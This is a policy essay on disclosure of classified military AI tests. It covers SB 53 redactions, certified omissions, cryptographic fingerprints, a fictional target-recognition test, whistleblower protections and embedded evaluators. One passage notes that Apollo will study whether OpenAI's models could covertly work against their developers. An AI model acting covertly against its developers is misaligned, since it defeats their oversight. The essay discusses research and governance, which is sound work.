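California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

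Readers therefore usually learn that something is missing and roughly why. But the developer decides what national security requires and doesn't need any official or auditor to agree. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a document breaks the rules, and the five-year requirement preserves the evidence.

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Pentagon and a developer could therefore override a duty to publish by agreeing to a confidentiality clause. The word "strictly" suggests that the exemption covers only what the contract forbids, but Californians would need to read the contract to know what that is.

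Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 will require developers above the same revenue threshold to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But a state cannot grant federal security clearances or order the Pentagon to open its records. An auditor under the law could examine a developer's commercial safety work, but would need federal permission to see a classified deployment.

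### Six kinds of partial disclosure

Since the law requires so little, any disclosure about classified AI tests would depend on new legislation or the Pentagon's own decision. Officials could combine several methods:

| Method | What the public learns | Main risk | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a classified annex | The conclusions | The summary is more favourable than the annex | The summary's author |
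| Methods and test counts | How large and how hard the test was | Opponents learn what testers look for | The people who chose the test items |
| Certified omissions | Which gaps secrecy rules compelled | The certifier defers to officials | The certifier |
| Dated declassification | The full report, years later | Officials postpone the date | Future officials |
| Incident counts | How often something goes wrong | Units stop reporting | The people who record incidents |
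| Cryptographic commitment | Whether anyone changed a sealed report | People assume that a sealed report is true | The report's author and custodian |

A summary is the easiest version to produce, and GAO already publishes versions of its reports without the sensitive parts, but readers can't tell whether the missing parts would have changed their minds. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, partly solved this problem when it assessed the risks of AI agents inside four developers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. An inspector who had read a classified annex could make the same statement without revealing the annex's contents.

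The amount of missing material is less informative. Anthropic has disclosed that it withheld data representing 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations from each of three outside research teams. In a report on a targeting system, even a share that small could be the part about mistaken strikes.

Evaluators can publish how many items of each kind they used, how they chose them, and whether the developer had seen any of them. Anthropic could have answered two of the main questions about its nuclear filter by giving the number of benign prompts and stating whether the final prompts were new. Secret items also remain useful for longer if the developer never sees them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.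 Classified prompts would still have to stay on an approved classified network, even if Google's staff could not read them.

A cleared certifier would review the full report and record who wanted each omission and why. It might announce that the Pentagon required 11 of a report's 14 omissions and the company chose the other three. In the disclosure model, separating required omissions from voluntary ones in this way led to the disclosure of hidden results. The company's three omissions would probably cause the most argument. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies, who said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

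The certifier should also be able to dispute the other 11. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment, and it lets cleared people challenge a classification they think is wrong. A certifier that never used this right would only be confirming that the information had been marked classified.

The same order requires officials to set a date or event for declassifying a new secret. If they can't choose an earlier date, the default is 10 years, which they can extend to 25. These periods suit a warplane better than an AI model that the Pentagon may replace within a year. Officials could instead release a model's test report when they withdraw the model, provided that testers had checked whether its replacement had the same weaknesses. Secrets about nuclear weapon design would need other rules, because a separate law protects them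 and sets no automatic date for declassification.

Declassification also takes staff. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Feinberg conceded in his memo that delays in releasing information erode public trust. The AI classification tools he is piloting might speed up releases, but they could also repeat mistakes faster than people did.

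Incident counts reveal little about any particular weapon. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will produce an anonymised annual report from January 2027. That report may omit incidents on classified networks because of the exemption for federal contracts. If the Pentagon considered exact numbers too revealing, it could publish ranges. A 2015 federal law already lets companies report the number of secret national security demands they receive in bands such as 0 to 499.

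Incident counts need a measure of use beside them, since 20 incidents in a million uses is a far better record than ten in a thousand. Publishing counts can also penalise honesty, because a command that investigates every odd recommendation will appear to have a worse system than one that ignores them.

### Sealing a report with a digital fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer or test office prove later that it hasn't changed a secret report. It works as follows:

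1. The author finishes the report and adds a long random number to the file.
2. A computer runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. This string is the fingerprint. Changing one comma in the report would produce a completely different one.
3. The author publishes the fingerprint with a date, and keeps the report and the random number on the classified network.
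4. Years later, the author releases both. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

The random number prevents an opponent from guessing the file's contents. If the sealed file contained only a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, an opponent could compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible scores in less than a second and see which one matched. With a random number of 256 binary digits in the file, the opponent would also have to guess that number, which is not feasible.

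To swap the report for a more flattering one, the author would need a second file with the same fingerprint. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, and the general search method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 followed by 38 zeros. Researchers have broken older functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, so a custodian should reseal long-lived secrets whenever a stronger function becomes available.

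A redacted release would not match the fingerprint, because redaction changes the file. The author can avoid this by sealing each section separately with its own random number. Officials could then release the scores for readers to verify while keeping the images secret.

A fingerprint does not prove that the report is true or that the test was fair. A developer could also fingerprint two reports, one in which the model passes and one in which it fails, then disclose whichever suits it. A public register could prevent this by giving each test a single numbered entry before it begins. The register would also show which tests started but never produced a report. A fingerprint cannot force anyone to disclose the report. It is also useless if the only copy of the report disappears, so a second body, such as an inspector general, should hold a copy.

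### A fictional target-recognition test

Suppose the Pentagon buys a system that marks missile launchers in drone images. Testers try it on 2,000 images from past operations, of which 400 show launchers and 1,600 show civilian vehicles. These are the invented results:

| Conditions | Launchers found | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 285 of 300 (95%) | 12 of 1,200 (1%) |
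| Dust | 75 of 100 (75%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |
| All images | 360 of 400 (90%) | 48 of 1,600 (3%) |

In a separate trial, testers also find that a certain kind of netting hides most launchers from the system.

The operator needs the figures for each condition most urgently. In an area with 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers, the system would on average mark about ten launchers and ten civilian vehicles in clear air. In dust it would mark seven or eight launchers and about 89 civilian vehicles, so only about one mark in 13 would be right. An officer who knew only the overall 3% error rate could trust the system far too much during a dust storm.

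| | Public | Cleared committee | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Date, supplier, tester and number of images | The test plan, contract and a sample of images | Which version passed, and for what use |
| Accuracy | Between 1% and 10% of civilian vehicles wrongly marked, depending on conditions | All the figures | The figures for each condition, with limits on use |
| The netting | Testers found a way to deceive the system, and whether the supplier has fixed it | A full description and the repair schedule | How to recognise the netting and what to check |
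| Omissions | Number and certified reasons | The material itself | Nothing missing that affects safe use |
| Later checks | Fingerprints, a release date and incident ranges | Sealed files and incident records | Warnings after updates or incidents |

The public range has to cover the worst condition in the test. If the Pentagon announced an overall rate of "1% to 5%", the statement would be true, but the rate in dust would fall outside that range. The committee can see both the range and the rate in dust, so it should check for this before publication.

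Defence officials could object that an opponent who reads "up to 10%" will look for the conditions that cause it. This is a reasonable concern about the netting, which the public version doesn't describe, but a less convincing one about dust, because armies already know that dust interferes with cameras.

The mosaics that Pozen described are a more serious worry. The supplier, date and image count for one system reveal little, but the same facts for 50 systems might show which mission the Pentagon was preparing for. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, warned Lawrence about this effect, but he also thought that most information isn't sensitive enough for a classification mistake to be worrying. Delaying the register's entries or grouping them by quarter would make the pattern harder to see, but would also postpone scrutiny by a few months.

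Fingerprints and register entries take minutes to produce, so even Hegseth's 30-day target for new models is no reason to omit them. Certifying every omission would take much longer. Officials could object to that workload, so Congress might require certification only for systems that influence the use of force.

Transparency advocates could reply that the public version still gives the Pentagon too much control. Citizens would not learn whether one in a hundred civilian vehicles was at risk or one in eleven, and the Pentagon could claim to be open while withholding the most important information. Patel has warned that voluntary explanations can turn into boilerplate. Requiring specific entries by law would help, as would letting the committee publish its own sentence on whether the summary was fair. But no annex or fingerprint will satisfy advocates who think voters should know the actual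 risk to civilians before a war, because this method deliberately gives that information to someone other than the public.

### Channels for employees who see wrongdoing

All these methods depend on the people who write the reports to be honest. If commanders in the example ignored the limit on use in dust, an engineer from the supplier might be the only outsider to notice.

The engineer could lawfully tell the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee that is allowed to receive classified information. Federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees for reporting to these bodies that someone has broken a law related to the contract, grossly mismanaged it or endangered public safety. An employee who is punished can complain to the inspector general, and can go to court if the Pentagon grants no relief within 210 days. But Congress wrote this law for contracts and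 grants, and the 2025 AI deals were prototype agreements, which fall outside many procurement rules, so it isn't certain that the protection applies to them.

It also excludes work for intelligence agencies, which have a separate procedure. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president urgent and credible, but the committees received it from the acting director of national intelligence weeks after the deadline, when the dispute was already public. If an official delayed an unknown engineer's complaint about a targeting model, the delay would attract much less attention.

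Officials can also retaliate by revoking an employee's clearance, which ends the employee's career in classified work. The law forbids revoking a clearance as punishment for a protected report. But since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have rarely been willing to review the merits of revocations, so the employee has to rely mainly on appeals within the executive branch.

SB 53 adds little for this engineer. It protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ten mistaken strikes that each killed eight people would not qualify. A state law also cannot authorise anyone to show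 classified records to a state official.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator without permission. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive company information and disputes Balesni's account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. On a classified project, speaking could also lead to prosecution.

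### Whether embedded evaluators reach classified work

These evaluators are part of a scheme Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September for outsiders to work inside AI companies and publish their findings. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone furthest. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company announced it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

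These are better terms than most cleared overseers have, but they don't extend to military use, partly because customer data is one of the exceptions. Even without that exception, an evaluator with the same access as Anthropic's employees could not see the Pentagon's prompts, because the employees themselves could not. Anthropic can give up its own veto, but the government would keep its power to classify. METR might still learn something useful by examining how Anthropic trained models for national security customers, as long as the training material was unclassified.

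Accenture was Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator. It also works for the Pentagon and might find it easier to supply cleared staff, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

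OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments will focus on "models during training and internal use". None of the four is due to examine how soldiers use a model. For example, Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run.

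Critics think the access is too narrow even for that work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But Apollo's terms include a good rule for secret work, which lets Apollo explain how any redaction OpenAI requests affects the conclusions.

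The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is broader in its wording. Its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), cover internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a committee of the board of directors. The controls should apply "during training and deployment", which could include deployment on a classified network, although none of the commitments mentions one. The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

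The accord also leaves out several companies that do classified work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include only four of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, counting xAI as part of SpaceX. The other four, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, did not sign, and neither did Palantir, whose software runs Maven. Even at a company that signed, an auditor who found a fault on a classified network could report it only to directors with the right clearance and a need to know.

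To bring these auditors into classified deployments, the Pentagon would have to name them in its contracts, sponsor their clearances and specify which records they could see. It has already agreed to let OpenAI's engineers work in command headquarters, so it could admit a few outside evaluators under similar security rules.
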